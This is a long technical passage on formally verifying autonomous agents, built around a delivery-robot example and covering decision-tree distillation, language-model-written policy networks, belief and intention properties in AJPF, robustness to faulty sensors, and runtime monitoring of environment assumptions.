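If a robot has to reach a destination, choosing among permitted actions can violate that requirement. When the delivery robot is at base with a full battery, moving and charging both leave it with a 0.99 chance of success, provided it acts well afterwards. If the table permits both, the tree might always select charging, and the robot would never leave. The table should therefore list only actions that make progress towards the goal.

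The tool in *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small tree whose success probability is within a chosen distance ε of the best possible value. A tree can often omit rarely visited states, but a single missing case can also make a controller fail. Some of the tool's simplifications provably lower the success probability by no more than ε. Others have no such guarantee, so Storm checks the finished tree. If the tree is too far from the optimum, the tool tries again with more cautious simplifications.

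In one example, a robot crosses a hillside and sometimes slides downhill. The exact tree had 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant states reduced this to 21 without loss, and allowing an ε of 0.001 reduced it to five. With an ε of 0.01, the tool produced trees with at most 15 nodes on 30 of 38 benchmarks, and 18 of these trees had only one node. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) searches for the best policy among small trees rather than copying an existing one. Kinská and colleagues found that this approach solved only 15 of the 38 benchmarks within the time limit.

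The user has to choose ε with the requirement in mind. The delivery robot can succeed with probability 0.99 at best and needs 0.98, so ε can be at most 0.01. With an ε of 0.02, the tool would accept a tree with the single action "move", although that tree fails the requirement.

### Networks written by language models

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, used language models to write the weights of policy networks directly as numbers. This can work because ReLUs can express rules exactly. For a whole number of battery units *b*, the expression

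max(0, b − 2) − max(0, b − 3)

is 1 if the battery is full and 0 otherwise. If we add a similar term that is 1 once the robot has left base, the sum can serve as the score for moving. With a constant score of 0.5 for charging, the network follows the recharge rule.

Gross's method has three steps. First, the language model receives the environment's PRISM code, the requirement, a short description and the shape of the network, and writes all the weights. It also lists the actions the network should take in some states, so that the software can detect weights that don't produce them. Second, the language model repairs the network using example decisions. Storm computes the optimal actions for the states where the outcome is still open, and the language model edits the weights based on where the network's actions differ. Third, COOL-MC builds the induced chain and Storm computes the probability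 of meeting the requirement. If the probability is too low, the language model receives the result, a sample of the network's decisions and one simulated run, and edits the weights again.

The main experiment used two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on three small environments, with three runs for each combination. All 18 networks reached the best possible probability after the first step. In a taxi task with two jobs, two of them chose an optimal action in only 39 percent of states, but their mistakes were in states that did not affect the result.

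Six further runs had a stricter requirement. The taxi had to complete both jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel. All six produced a network that satisfied this with probability 1. In one run, the first network already did so, though its accuracy on the example decisions was 37.9 percent. The second step raised its accuracy to 98.4 percent, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. One round of feedback from model checking restored it to 1. By the bound above, a change from 1 to 0 is possible only if *d* is 1, so the first network was certain to reach a state in which the repaired one acted differently.

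Even 100 percent accuracy would not have guaranteed reaching the goal. Gross counts an action as optimal if the best result is still possible afterwards. A delivery robot that always charges when it is at base and always moves when it is anywhere else makes no mistakes by this measure, but it never reaches its destination.

The experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on larger problems. The networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 units, and the language models' training data may have included the environments, which are publicly available. The language models also made errors in long lists of numbers. Of their 95 answers, 40 had the wrong network shape, usually because a matrix had a few rows too many or too few.

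### Which mechanism to deploy

The proof applies only if the robot runs the mechanism that the tool checked. With VIPER, this is the tree, including any repairs. In Gross's experiment, it is the final network, which Storm checked, and the more accurate version from the second step would have been the wrong one to deploy. The wrapper has to match too, since dtControl 2+ε, unlike COOL-MC, replaces an unavailable action with a random available one. The operator can deploy either the original or the copy only if the tree is exact. Ashok and colleagues make deployment easier by exporting trees as C code made up only of nested if-else statements.

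An operator may still prefer the original because it performs better. In a simulated running task, for example, Bastani and colleagues' tree scored 4,014 and the network 4,189. The operator can then use the bound to apply a proof about the copy to the original. Suppose a tree for the delivery robot provably succeeds with probability 0.99. The operator runs the original network in a simulator and compares its action with the tree's at every step. If the actions match throughout 299 deliveries, *d* is at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, and the network meets the requirement of 0.98 with the same confidence.

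A delivery that fails through bad luck does not count against the network in this test if the tree would have made the same choices. A network that differs from the tree in one delivery out of a thousand would pass about 74 percent of the time. The always-go rule differs in one delivery out of ten and would almost certainly fail the test.

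## Properties about beliefs, goals and intentions

A copy that always makes the same choices as the original has the same runs, but it may lack something that a requirement refers to, such as a belief. Suppose the operator of the delivery robot requires that it never start moving while it believes its battery is low. A model checker can look up the beliefs that an agent program stores, but a decision tree that copies the program's choices has no stored beliefs to look up.

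Requirements about beliefs, goals and intentions cover an agent's reasons as well as its actions. Dennis and colleagues argue that these requirements help establish whether an agent would make the same decisions as a human operator, given the same information from its sensors. They also point out that accident investigators may need to know what information the system had and what it was trying to achieve.

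### AJPF's property language

The model checker AJPF combines the temporal operators of LTL with operators that read the agent's data structures. Dennis and colleagues define five such operators. Each applies to an atomic statement *f* without variables, such as `battery(2)`, and all except P also name an agent *ag*.

| Formula | True if |
|---|---|
| B(ag, f) | *f* follows from the agent's beliefs |
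| G(ag, f) | *f* is one of the agent's goals |
| A(ag, f) | the last action that changed the environment was *f*, and this agent took it |
| I(ag, f) | *f* is one of the agent's goals, and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| P(f) | *f* is true in the environment |

The version in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* adds ID(ag, f), which is true if agent *ag* intends to take action *f*. G stands for goals here, so "always" is written □ and "eventually" is written ◇. Larger formulas combine these operators with "or", "not", U ("until") and R ("release"), from which □ and ◇ can be defined.

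A belief does not have to be stored to count. Interpreters built with the AIL can derive beliefs from rules, so the programmer of the delivery robot could write

```
low :- at(base) & not battery(3)
```

and B(robot, low) would then be true whenever the robot believes that it is at base without a full battery.

It takes some care to write the operator's requirement in this language. An obvious attempt is

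□ ¬(A(robot, move) ∧ B(robot, low))

but a program that follows the recharge rule can violate this formula. If its first move from a full battery fails, the robot is at base with two units. Its last action was a move, and it now believes `low`, although it is about to charge. The operator A looks back at an action already taken, whereas the requirement is about the decision to act. With the newer operator, we can write

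□ (B(robot, low) → ¬ID(robot, move))

The recharge program satisfies this formula. The committed program violates it, because it still intends to move after a failed attempt.

A requirement about beliefs can also fail to cover cases where the agent lacks the relevant belief. If the battery gauge returns nothing, a robot may have no belief about its battery. A requirement that the robot never moves from base while believing that its battery is low would then allow it to set off. The stricter requirement is that the robot intends to move from base only while it believes that the battery is full. In the AIL, Dennis and colleagues distinguish not believing a statement from believing that it is false.

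Properties can also link beliefs to later intentions. In a search-and-rescue example by Dennis and colleagues, if a robot believes that it has found a trapped person, it must eventually either believe that the person is free or intend to free them. When a collision is unavoidable, the autonomous taxi in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* must choose a direction with low expected damage if there is one, and otherwise a direction with moderate damage if there is one. AJPF checks this requirement for every combination of damage levels that the simulated environment can generate.

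AJPF's operators accept only atomic statements, so they cannot express a belief about the future or about another agent's beliefs. AgentSpeak has a partial substitute for beliefs about another agent's beliefs, because it can store the source of each belief. Vieira and colleagues prove that two agents with certain plans for exchanging messages will eventually both believe a statement, and each believe that the other believes it. In the proof, "the dispatcher believes that the robot believes it has arrived" means that the dispatcher has stored the belief "arrived" with the robot as its source. The proof assumes, among other things, that both agents eventually deal with every event and that no other plan deletes the belief. If the robot later corrects its position and drops the belief, the dispatcher's stored belief does not change automatically.

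### False beliefs and knowledge

In the AgentSpeak translation by Bordini and colleagues, the default belief revision copies every new percept into the belief base and removes beliefs that no longer match a percept, so a belief is the latest reading. If the delivery robot's gauge is stuck at three, the robot always believes `battery(3)`, never derives `low`, and moves whenever it is at base. It satisfies the belief formula in every run, but it behaves like the always-go rule and succeeds with probability only 0.972.

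Theories of distributed systems use a different notion, knowledge, which cannot be false in this way. In an interpreted system, each global state consists of a state of the environment and a local state for each agent. An agent knows φ in a global state if φ is true in every reachable global state in which the agent has the same local state. The actual global state is one of these, so whatever the agent knows is true.

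This definition applies to the product of a mechanism and its environment, where the local state is the mechanism's internal state together with its current observation. To find what the robot knows, the verifier groups the reachable states by local state and checks which statements are true throughout each group. With the stuck gauge, the robot at base has the same local state whether its battery contains one, two or three units, so it never knows that the battery is full, even when it is. Requiring the robot to leave base only when it knows that its battery is full would reveal the fault that the belief formula misses.

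Knowledge can be attributed equally to a policy table, a network or a language model, since each has a local state. In 2013, Dennis and colleagues said they hoped to add a knowledge operator to AJPF. Knowledge depends on the information available to the mechanism, which the mechanism may not use. Suppose the robot has no gauge but records how many times it has tried to move since it last charged. If it is still at base after one attempt from a full battery, it knows that it has two units left, even if its program never works this out.

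Two mechanisms can also make the same choices but know different things. Suppose one robot has an exact battery gauge and another has only a lamp that lights when the battery is full. Both can follow the recharge rule. Halfway to the site with two units left, only the robot with the gauge knows its battery level, because the other robot's lamp would also be off with one unit left. Their behaviour has the same observable properties, but a proof about what one robot knows does not apply to the other.

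What an agent knows is guaranteed to be true only within the model. If the verifier's environment model assumes that the gauge always works, the verifier will conclude that the robot with the stuck gauge knows its battery is full, even when it isn't.

### Which principles of rationality hold in AgentSpeak?

Logics of rational agency include principles that relate beliefs, desires and intentions. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) formalises the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention and treats intention as equal in status to belief and desire, not reducible to them. According to Bratman's asymmetry thesis, it is irrational to intend something while believing that you will not do it, but it can be rational to intend it without believing that you will. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff extended this idea to nine principles covering each pair of attitudes.

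Bordini and Moreira (2004), in *Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages*, examined which of the nine principles AgentSpeak satisfies. They first had to define when an AgentSpeak agent believes, desires or intends something, which they did in terms of the language's operational semantics. This turned the principles into statements about a program's data structures, which can be proved or disproved.

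AJPF's definitions allow a similar exercise. The table applies them to an AgentSpeak-style delivery program and counts its goals as desires.

| Principle | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| The agent never intends *f* while believing that *f* will not happen | not guaranteed |
| It can intend *f* without believing that *f* will happen | yes |
| It can believe *f* without intending *f* | yes |
| It never intends *f* while desiring the opposite | not guaranteed |
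| It can intend *f* without desiring *f* | no |
| It can desire *f* without intending *f* | yes |
| It never desires *f* while believing that *f* will not happen | not guaranteed |
| It can desire *f* without believing that *f* will happen | yes |
| It can believe *f* without desiring *f* | yes |

Five principles hold, and the delivery program illustrates each. The program believes its battery is full without wanting or intending it to be. It can want and intend to reach the site without any belief about whether it will succeed. A new delivery goal is a desire but not an intention until the program selects a plan for it.

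An agent cannot intend something without desiring it, because AJPF defines an intention as a goal with a selected plan. This would change if intentions were stored separately from goals.

The other three principles fail because the interpreter never checks whether goals and beliefs are consistent. The robot can store the belief `blocked(route)` and still adopt a plan to reach the site. It can also pursue the goals `at(base)` and `at(site)` at once. A programmer can rule this out with suitable guards, and AJPF can then check whether a particular program never intends to reach the site while it believes the route is blocked. A verifier should not assume that every AgentSpeak program has this property.

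Other languages relate goals to beliefs differently. In the semantics of GOAL, as Dennis and colleagues present it, an agent cannot adopt a goal it already believes achieved, and it drops a goal as soon as an action leads it to believe the goal is achieved. AgentSpeak has no such rule, so an agent can have the goal `at(site)` when it already believes it is at the site. A proof that relies on GOAL's rule would fail for an AgentSpeak version of the same agent.

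Goals also satisfy weaker logical laws than beliefs. A GOAL agent believes everything that follows from its belief base, so if it believes two statements, it also believes their conjunction. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* shows that an agent can have two goals without having their conjunction as a goal, and that its goals may even contradict each other. For example, the delivery robot can have one goal of being at base to charge and another of being at the site to deliver, without having the impossible goal of being at both at once.

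### Do policies have beliefs?

Vieira and colleagues note that there is no principled way to attribute mental states to arbitrary software. For example, if an old program is wrapped so that it can exchange messages with agents, no one can prove that it sends only messages it believes, because nothing defines when the program believes something. Strictly speaking, their own definitions apply only to AgentSpeak.

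On this view, a requirement about beliefs is undefined for the delivery robot's policy table, because the entry (base, 2) → charge links a reading directly to an action, with nothing in between that could be a belief. The operator can instead require that the robot never move when it is at base and the gauge shows less than three. This change loses little if the original agent program merely copied its readings into its belief base, but more if the program's beliefs also depended on messages, earlier observations or rules.

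Another approach is to define mental states by behaviour. We could say that the robot believes its battery is low if it acts as would be best with a low battery. At base, the best action with a low battery is to charge, so a robot that moves does not count as believing its battery is low, and the requirement can never fail. The definition is useful only if the evidence for the belief comes from other behaviour. For example, if the robot turned down an additional parcel because of its battery and then set off anyway, the requirement could fail.

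Behavioural definitions of intention have progressed further. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, mentioned earlier for its treatment of memory, compares what an agent does with what it could have done. For a given event, a model checker computes the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could achieve. The gap between them is the agent's scope of agency. If the gap is large and the agent's policy comes close to the highest probability, this counts as evidence that the agent intended the event. One way to express how close it comes is

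(P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

where P is the probability under the agent's own policy.

If the robot starts with a full battery, its probability of reaching the site can be as low as 0, because it could charge forever, and as high as 0.99. The always-go rule scores 0.98 and the recharge rule scores 1, so the robot appears to intend the delivery under both. The results are less convincing for the event "the robot runs out of power before it arrives".

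| Start at base with | Lowest | Highest | Always-go rule | Recharge rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three units | 0 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.01 |
| two units | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| one unit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

With one unit of charge, the robot has complete control over whether it runs out of power, and the always-go rule guarantees that it will. By this measure, the evidence that the robot intends to run out of power is as strong as possible, even though its policy ignores the battery.

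The paper recommends analysing related scenarios to gain confidence in such a verdict. Varying this robot's starting battery level doesn't help, because moving is the surest way to run out of power from every level. A robot that wanted an empty battery would choose the same actions from each level as one that ignored its battery. Telling them apart would require a richer environment, such as one with a pointless detour that only the robot wanting an empty battery would take.

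### Reading beliefs from activations

We could also look for beliefs inside the network. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a network's internal activations. The small network in the section on policies has one hidden unit, h = max(0, b − 1), which takes the values 0, 1 and 2 for one, two and three units of charge. A probe that outputs "full" when h is above 1.5 classifies every battery level correctly.

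The probe's accuracy alone does not show that the network uses this value. To test that, we can change h and see whether the action changes. With two units in the battery, h is 1 and the network charges. If we set h to 2, the score for charging becomes 3 and the score for moving becomes 3.2, so the network moves, as it would with a full battery. If the network had another hidden unit with the same values but no connection to either score, a probe on that unit would be just as accurate, but changing the unit would never affect the action.

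Even if the network uses the value, its meaning is not fully determined. Suppose a noisy gauge reads 2.7. Then h is 1.7, and the network moves because moving scores 2.72 and charging scores 2.7. A probe with a threshold of 1.5 reports "full", so the robot complies with the requirement, but a probe with a threshold of 1.8 reports "low", so the robot violates it. Both probes classify every whole number of units correctly, and nothing in the network gives a reason to choose one over the other. Setting the threshold at about 1.67, where the network switches from charging to moving, again makes the requirement true by definition.

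In experiments from 2026, Gross had language models write network weights directly. A rule such as "the battery is full" can then correspond to a known group of units, and whoever writes the weights can document what those units mean. Ordinary training provides no such record. In the taxi study by Gross, Betten and Spieker, networks with the same Markov chain relied on different inputs, so a probe fitted to one network may be useless for another, even though their PCTL properties are the same.

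Language models are even harder to verify because, even with a good probe, proving that an activation never occurs together with a certain action would require analysing the model's arithmetic, which Marzari and colleagues consider an open problem for transformers. A verifier might instead treat a written note in the model's context, such as "battery is low", as a belief. The verifier can test a note in the same way as an activation, by editing it, running the model again and checking whether the action changes. If the action stays the same, the note is a poor guide to why the model chose it.

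### Supplying a mapping

Transferring a property about beliefs or intentions requires a definition of those terms for both mechanisms. The definition specifies which of the property's mental terms are true in each local state. The verifier adds these truth values to the induced model as labels, and the property becomes an ordinary temporal formula. The relations from the section on temporal properties then apply if they take the new labels into account.

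The choice of mapping can change whether a requirement holds. The behaviour tree whose sequence has memory stores a variable `ready` once the robot has passed the battery check. Suppose the requirement is that the robot never moves while believing that its battery is low. If an engineer treats `ready` as the belief that the battery is charged, the requirement holds, because the tree attempts a move only when `ready` is true. If the engineer defines the belief by the current gauge reading, the requirement fails, because after a failed first move the robot moves again with a low reading of two.

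Both mappings are defensible. In the engineer's reading of `ready`, the robot has an outdated belief, while in the reading based on the gauge, it has a correct belief and ignores it. The operator should therefore choose the mapping before checking the property, and make sure that it does not depend on the action that the property restricts. A similar task arises in AJPF, where Dennis and colleagues require the AIL's definitions of belief and goal to agree with those of each agent language, and require developers to replace any definitions that do not.

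## Wrong sensor readings and wrong environment models

Most of the proofs about the delivery robot assume that its sensor readings are exact and its environment model is correct. Real gauges drift, and a wet floor can change how often a move succeeds. A proof can allow for such errors, but someone must first state how large they may be.

### Defining robustness

A perturbation set contains the observations that a mechanism might receive in a given situation, usually including the correct one. A property is robust if it holds whichever observation from the set the mechanism receives at each step. This definition does not depend on how the mechanism turns observations into actions.

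*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) formalises wrong sensor readings with an imaginary adversary that replaces the policy's observations. The policy acts on the false observation, but the environment transitions from the true state. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes the perturbation set around a state *s* as *B*(*s*) and describes it as usually small.

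*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) finds the worst case for a fixed policy by treating the adversary as the agent in a new MDP, where each action is a choice of false reading and the original policy is part of the environment. The paper proves that some optimal adversary is deterministic, so it always gives the same false reading in the same state. Storm can therefore compute the worst case for a small model as it would for any other MDP. The same approach works for a mechanism with memory if the states also include the mechanism's internal state.

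### A gauge that may be off by one

Suppose the delivery robot's gauge shows a whole number from 0 to 3 and may be wrong by one unit at each step. The robot follows the recharge rule, so at base it moves only if the gauge shows 3.

| True charge at base | Possible readings | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| three units | 2, 3 | charge, move |
| two units | 1, 2, 3 | charge, move |
| one unit | 0, 1, 2 | charge |

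The robot is most likely to run flat if the gauge shows 3 when only two units are left. Let *y* be the probability of running flat from a full battery. If the first move succeeds, the robot is halfway with two units and runs flat with probability 0.01. If it fails, the robot tries again with two units. A success then leaves it halfway with one unit, where it runs flat with probability 0.1, and another failure leaves it at base with one unit, where it always charges. Therefore

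y = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1y)

which gives y = 0.018/0.99, or about 0.0182. With an exact gauge the probability is 0.01. A requirement that the robot run flat in at most 2 percent of deliveries therefore survives the faulty gauge.

The delivery requirement fails if a full battery always reads 2, because the robot keeps charging forever and the guaranteed probability of delivery is 0. Opposite errors harm the two requirements, since a high reading makes the robot leave too early and a low one keeps it at base. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* likewise uses separate adversaries for the reward and the safety cost.

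Letting the robot leave on a reading of 2 or 3 gets it moving again, but it may set off with one unit, and the guaranteed probability of delivery is only 0.972. The guarantee rises to 0.982 if the robot uses memory, always attempting a move right after charging, or at the start with a full battery, and otherwise following the gauge.

These figures are worst cases. If the gauge instead shows one of the possible readings at random each time, all equally likely, the ordinary recharge rule delivers with probability 0.987 and passes. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) uses this kind of average, the expected return over a distribution of perturbations. An average suits random noise but can be misleading for a gauge that repeats the same error.

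### Stable actions and stable runs

Robustness can also refer to a single decision. *CROP* (2021) defines one certificate for how stable a policy's action is in a given state. It defines another that gives a lower bound on the total reward when every observation in a run may be wrong by up to a fixed amount.

Whether an action is stable in one state does not determine whether a property of the whole run is stable. With one unit at base, the delivery robot charges under every possible reading, yet it may never deliver because of what happens when its battery is full. Conversely, the 2 percent limit on running flat holds even though the robot's action with two units depends on the reading.

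If a memoryless mechanism takes the same action for every possible reading in each state it can reach, gauge errors don't change its behavior, so it satisfies the same temporal properties as it would without them. Such a mechanism can still be bad, like the always-go rule, which ignores the gauge and misses the delivery requirement with or without errors.

If a mechanism has memory, checking that a false reading leaves its current action unchanged is not enough, because the mechanism may store the reading and act on it later. When actions are continuous, a check may accept small changes in the output. Marzari and colleagues warn that errors can compound, so a policy that is locally robust at every step may still violate safety over a long run. For example, if each wrong reading can push a vehicle one centimetre off course, 50 of them could push it into a wall half a metre away.

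*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends bounds on the reward from a whole run to measures that take risk into account. In its experiments, policies trained to avoid risk generally had better guarantees, especially when the permitted errors were large. However, too much risk aversion made the guarantees worse because the policies became overly conservative.

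### What counts as a small error

For a neural network, the perturbation set is usually a numeric ball, meaning all inputs within a certain distance of the correct one. The solvers used for single decisions can search such a ball. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead, which must not choose to go forward for any sensor values in the ball.

For an agent program, a perturbation is a false or missing belief. Replacing `battery(2)` with `battery(3)` or `battery(0)` changes one belief either way, and the guard `not battery(3)` is true for both 0 and 2. There is no natural distance between having a belief and not having it.

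For a language model, a perturbation is altered text. In Gross and colleagues' taxi task, the prompt gives the remaining fuel as a number, so a faulty gauge changes that number. The wording can also change while the facts stay the same, and changing one letter can reverse the meaning, as when "the battery is not full" becomes "the battery is now full".

One could instead measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. *The King is Naked* (2021) points out that most embeddings do not cover the whole numeric space, so a ball around a word can contain points that correspond to no word. It proposes semantic robustness, which tests models on meaningful linguistic variations. *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (2022) adds that bounded changes to embeddings do not necessarily preserve meaning, and uses word substitutions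 intended to preserve each word's grammatical role. Such substitutions can still change the facts, since "full" and "empty" are both adjectives.

A radius of 1 can therefore mean different things for different mechanisms. To compare them, the verifier can define the error at the sensor ("the gauge may be off by one") and pass each possible reading through each mechanism's input processing. Errors that arise later, such as a reworded prompt, need a separate perturbation set.

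Two mechanisms that behave identically with a working sensor can also behave differently when it fails. The agent program that charges when `not battery(3)` is true and the first behaviour tree for "recharge if low" both follow the recharge rule. If the gauge stops giving readings, the program has no belief `battery(3)`, so it charges forever. In the tree, if the check "Battery below full?" fails for lack of a reading, the tick goes on to Move, and the tree behaves like the always-go rule. A bisimulation between models that assume a working gauge does not cover this case.

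### Proving claims about choices

Dennis and colleagues avoid specifying the size of the error by letting the agent receive every combination of a chosen set of perceptions. They prove claims about what the agent chooses given its beliefs, such as that it never believes something bad is happening, or never takes a certain action without believing that it is safe. They do not prove that nothing bad ever happens.

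The method starts by listing every outside input that can reach the agent's reasoning. In the satellite system, a separate component called an abstraction engine turns numbers such as fuel pressure into beliefs such as "this thruster is broken", so its code shows which beliefs can arrive. The possible messages come from the other agents' code. The method then replaces the physical system with a simple environment that supplies a random selection of these inputs whenever the agent acts. During verification, AJPF explores every possible selection. The inputs can change only when the agent acts, because the model treats reasoning as instantaneous.

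The delivery robot's gauge could show any value, or none, after every action. As with the stuck gauge earlier, a program that moves from base only when it believes the battery is full would satisfy the belief formula in every case, but the probability of the battery running flat could rise to 0.028.

### Rescue robots, satellites and a car

In the simplest case study, a robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a person buried in rubble. At each step, its sensors may or may not report a person. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. They also proved that if it never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square.

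A second robot lifts the rubble. The researchers checked each robot separately and combined the results, assuming that messages always arrive. Each check is much smaller than a search of both programs together. When the lifting robot relies on its sensors to report that the rubble is gone, they may never do so. The researchers therefore proved the earlier property, which is also satisfied by an intention to free the person.

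The satellite program was a harder test because its developers had not written it to be verified. Each satellite takes up a position in a formation and can switch fuel lines if one breaks. The table lists some of the checks.

| Agent and situation | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no thruster failures | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, one thruster may break | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, any of three thrusters may break | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
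| Leader arranging four satellites in a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader changing a square into a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The checks use different inputs and prove different properties. With one thruster that may break, the check proves that the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position, provided that planning, movement and repairs all succeed. With three, it proves only that, if planning succeeds, the satellite eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. Adding the repair assumptions for all three thrusters made the property's automaton too large to build in a reasonable time.

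Model checking also exposed faults that simulation and physical tests had missed. For example, the program had no suitable plan if a thruster broke after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre, or if a repaired thruster broke again. The researchers added plans for these cases.

The last case study is a car with adaptive cruise control. Other researchers had already used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion, to prove that cars do not collide if they obey certain rules on acceleration and distance. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also pursues goals, such as driving at the speed limit, and proved that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. In a version with several lanes, the agent changes lanes only when it believes this is safe.

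Some inputs in these checks were contradictory, such as a driver braking and accelerating at the same time. The researchers note that a broken sensor could send both signals. But each additional yes-or-no perception can double the number of input combinations, and they describe the method as very slow.

A less cautious alternative is to use probabilities. Dennis and colleagues wanted results that assume, for instance, that sensor data are correct 98 percent of the time. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* can provide such results if the designer supplies probability distributions for the agent's perceptions and the feedback from its actions. If those distributions are wrong, the computed probabilities may be wrong too.

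### From choices to outcomes

None of these proofs shows that the person is rescued or that the car avoids a collision. Dennis and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that any proof about the real world rests on assumptions, which are often hidden inside an environment model. They prefer to state these assumptions as formulas and add them to what they have proved about the agent.

The rescue example assumes that the robot's sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays in one square. These assumptions and the claim that the robot either sees a person or visits every square together imply that the robot finds the person. An automated prover confirmed the argument for the 3 × 3 grid. Without the assumption that the person stays still, the proof fails, because the person could keep moving out of the robot's way.

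An assumption should be no stronger than necessary. For the delivery robot, two conditions weaker than an exact gauge are enough: the gauge never shows 3 when one unit is left, and it eventually shows 3 when the battery is full. Under these conditions, a robot following the recharge rule delivers with probability at least 0.982, even if the gauge sometimes shows 3 with two units left.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) automates the search for such conditions. Its algorithm takes a safety property and a model of the rest of the system, and computes the weakest assumption about the outputs of a neural network that interprets sensor data. Proving that the network satisfies this assumption is infeasible because the network is complex and its surroundings are hard to model. The paper instead uses the assumption to monitor the network during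 operation and to guide its training and testing.

Separate checks can support other assumptions. The KeYmaera proof covers the car's motion, while AJPF covers the agent's decisions. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, 2020) describes similar checks on a simulated Mars rover. AJPF verifies the agent, the program verifier Dafny verifies the agent's interface with the environment, and a third tool checks a model of the software that carries out the agent's actions. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022), each module of a robot has a contract, and AJPF checks the agent against its contract. The overall argument still depends on the modules' guarantees matching other modules' assumptions.

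Some assumptions are numbers in the environment model. The delivery robot's model gives every move a success probability of 0.9. If the true value is *p*, the recharge rule delivers with probability

1 − (1 − p)²

so it meets the requirement of 0.98 as long as *p* is at least about 0.859. In an interval MDP, the verifier enters a range for each uncertain probability instead of a single value. Volk and colleagues describe Storm's support for such models. With a range from 0.88 to 0.92, the guaranteed probability of delivery is 0.9856.

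Curcio and colleagues instead sample disturbances that can include modelling errors, sensor noise and actuator faults. They tested their controllers on a physical cart-pole and a quadrotor. They compared controllers from the first and last stages of training and concluded that a large verified operating region was essential for successful deployment.

### Monitoring the assumptions

Developers often cannot check assumptions about the environment in advance because they do not yet know where the system will operate. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) therefore combines verification before deployment with a monitor that checks the assumptions afterwards. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes earlier work in which an alarm shows that a previous verification result no longer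 applies. In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016), adding a monitor ensured safety in more situations than the original assumptions covered.

*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) generates such a monitor from a robot's specification. The monitor compares the inputs before a step, the robot's outputs and the inputs after the step, and returns the assumptions they violate. Suppose the delivery robot's gauge shows 3, the robot attempts a move, and the gauge then shows 1. This violates the assumption that a move uses one unit and the gauge is exact, but the monitor cannot determine which part of the assumption is wrong.

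A monitor for the weaker gauge conditions can count moves. After a charge and two failed moves at base, one unit should be left, so a reading of 3 triggers an alarm. The robot can then ignore the gauge and charge. The condition that a full battery *eventually* reads 3 is harder to monitor because a correct reading could always come later, so in practice the monitor needs a deadline, such as three readings after a charge.

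The monitor itself may receive bad data. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) extends the monitoring of LTL properties to cases where the monitor has incomplete information about the system. Sokolsky and colleagues found a related problem in software, where an input library may change the data before the monitored component receives them. Before deployment, they check that the monitor's alarms correspond to real violations of the assumptions.

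A monitor can also predict failures, as long as the system still behaves as its model allows. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) demonstrates this with a rover that inspects a simulated nuclear waste store. In the model, a high radiation reading always leads the rover to return and abort its mission, so after such a reading the monitor reports that the rover can no longer complete the mission, before the rover aborts. If the rover instead drives to another inspection point, the monitor reports that the rover has departed from the model, and the predictions no longer apply. The method does not predict sensor failures that the model leaves out.

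*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) looks for assumptions relevant to safety and gives an upper limit on the chance that a system stays safe when they fail. By this standard, "the gauge is exact" is a poor assumption to monitor for the delivery robot's safety. When the gauge is off by one, the robot still avoids running flat with probability at least 0.98, so most alarms would be unnecessary.

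Assumptions about probabilities take longer to test, because a single failed move is compatible with any success rate below 1. A monitor needs roughly 470 attempted moves to distinguish a success rate of 0.9 from 0.85 with a 5 percent chance of error in either direction. The robot makes about two moves per delivery, so it could complete more than 200 deliveries before the monitor detected that the robot no longer met the requirement.
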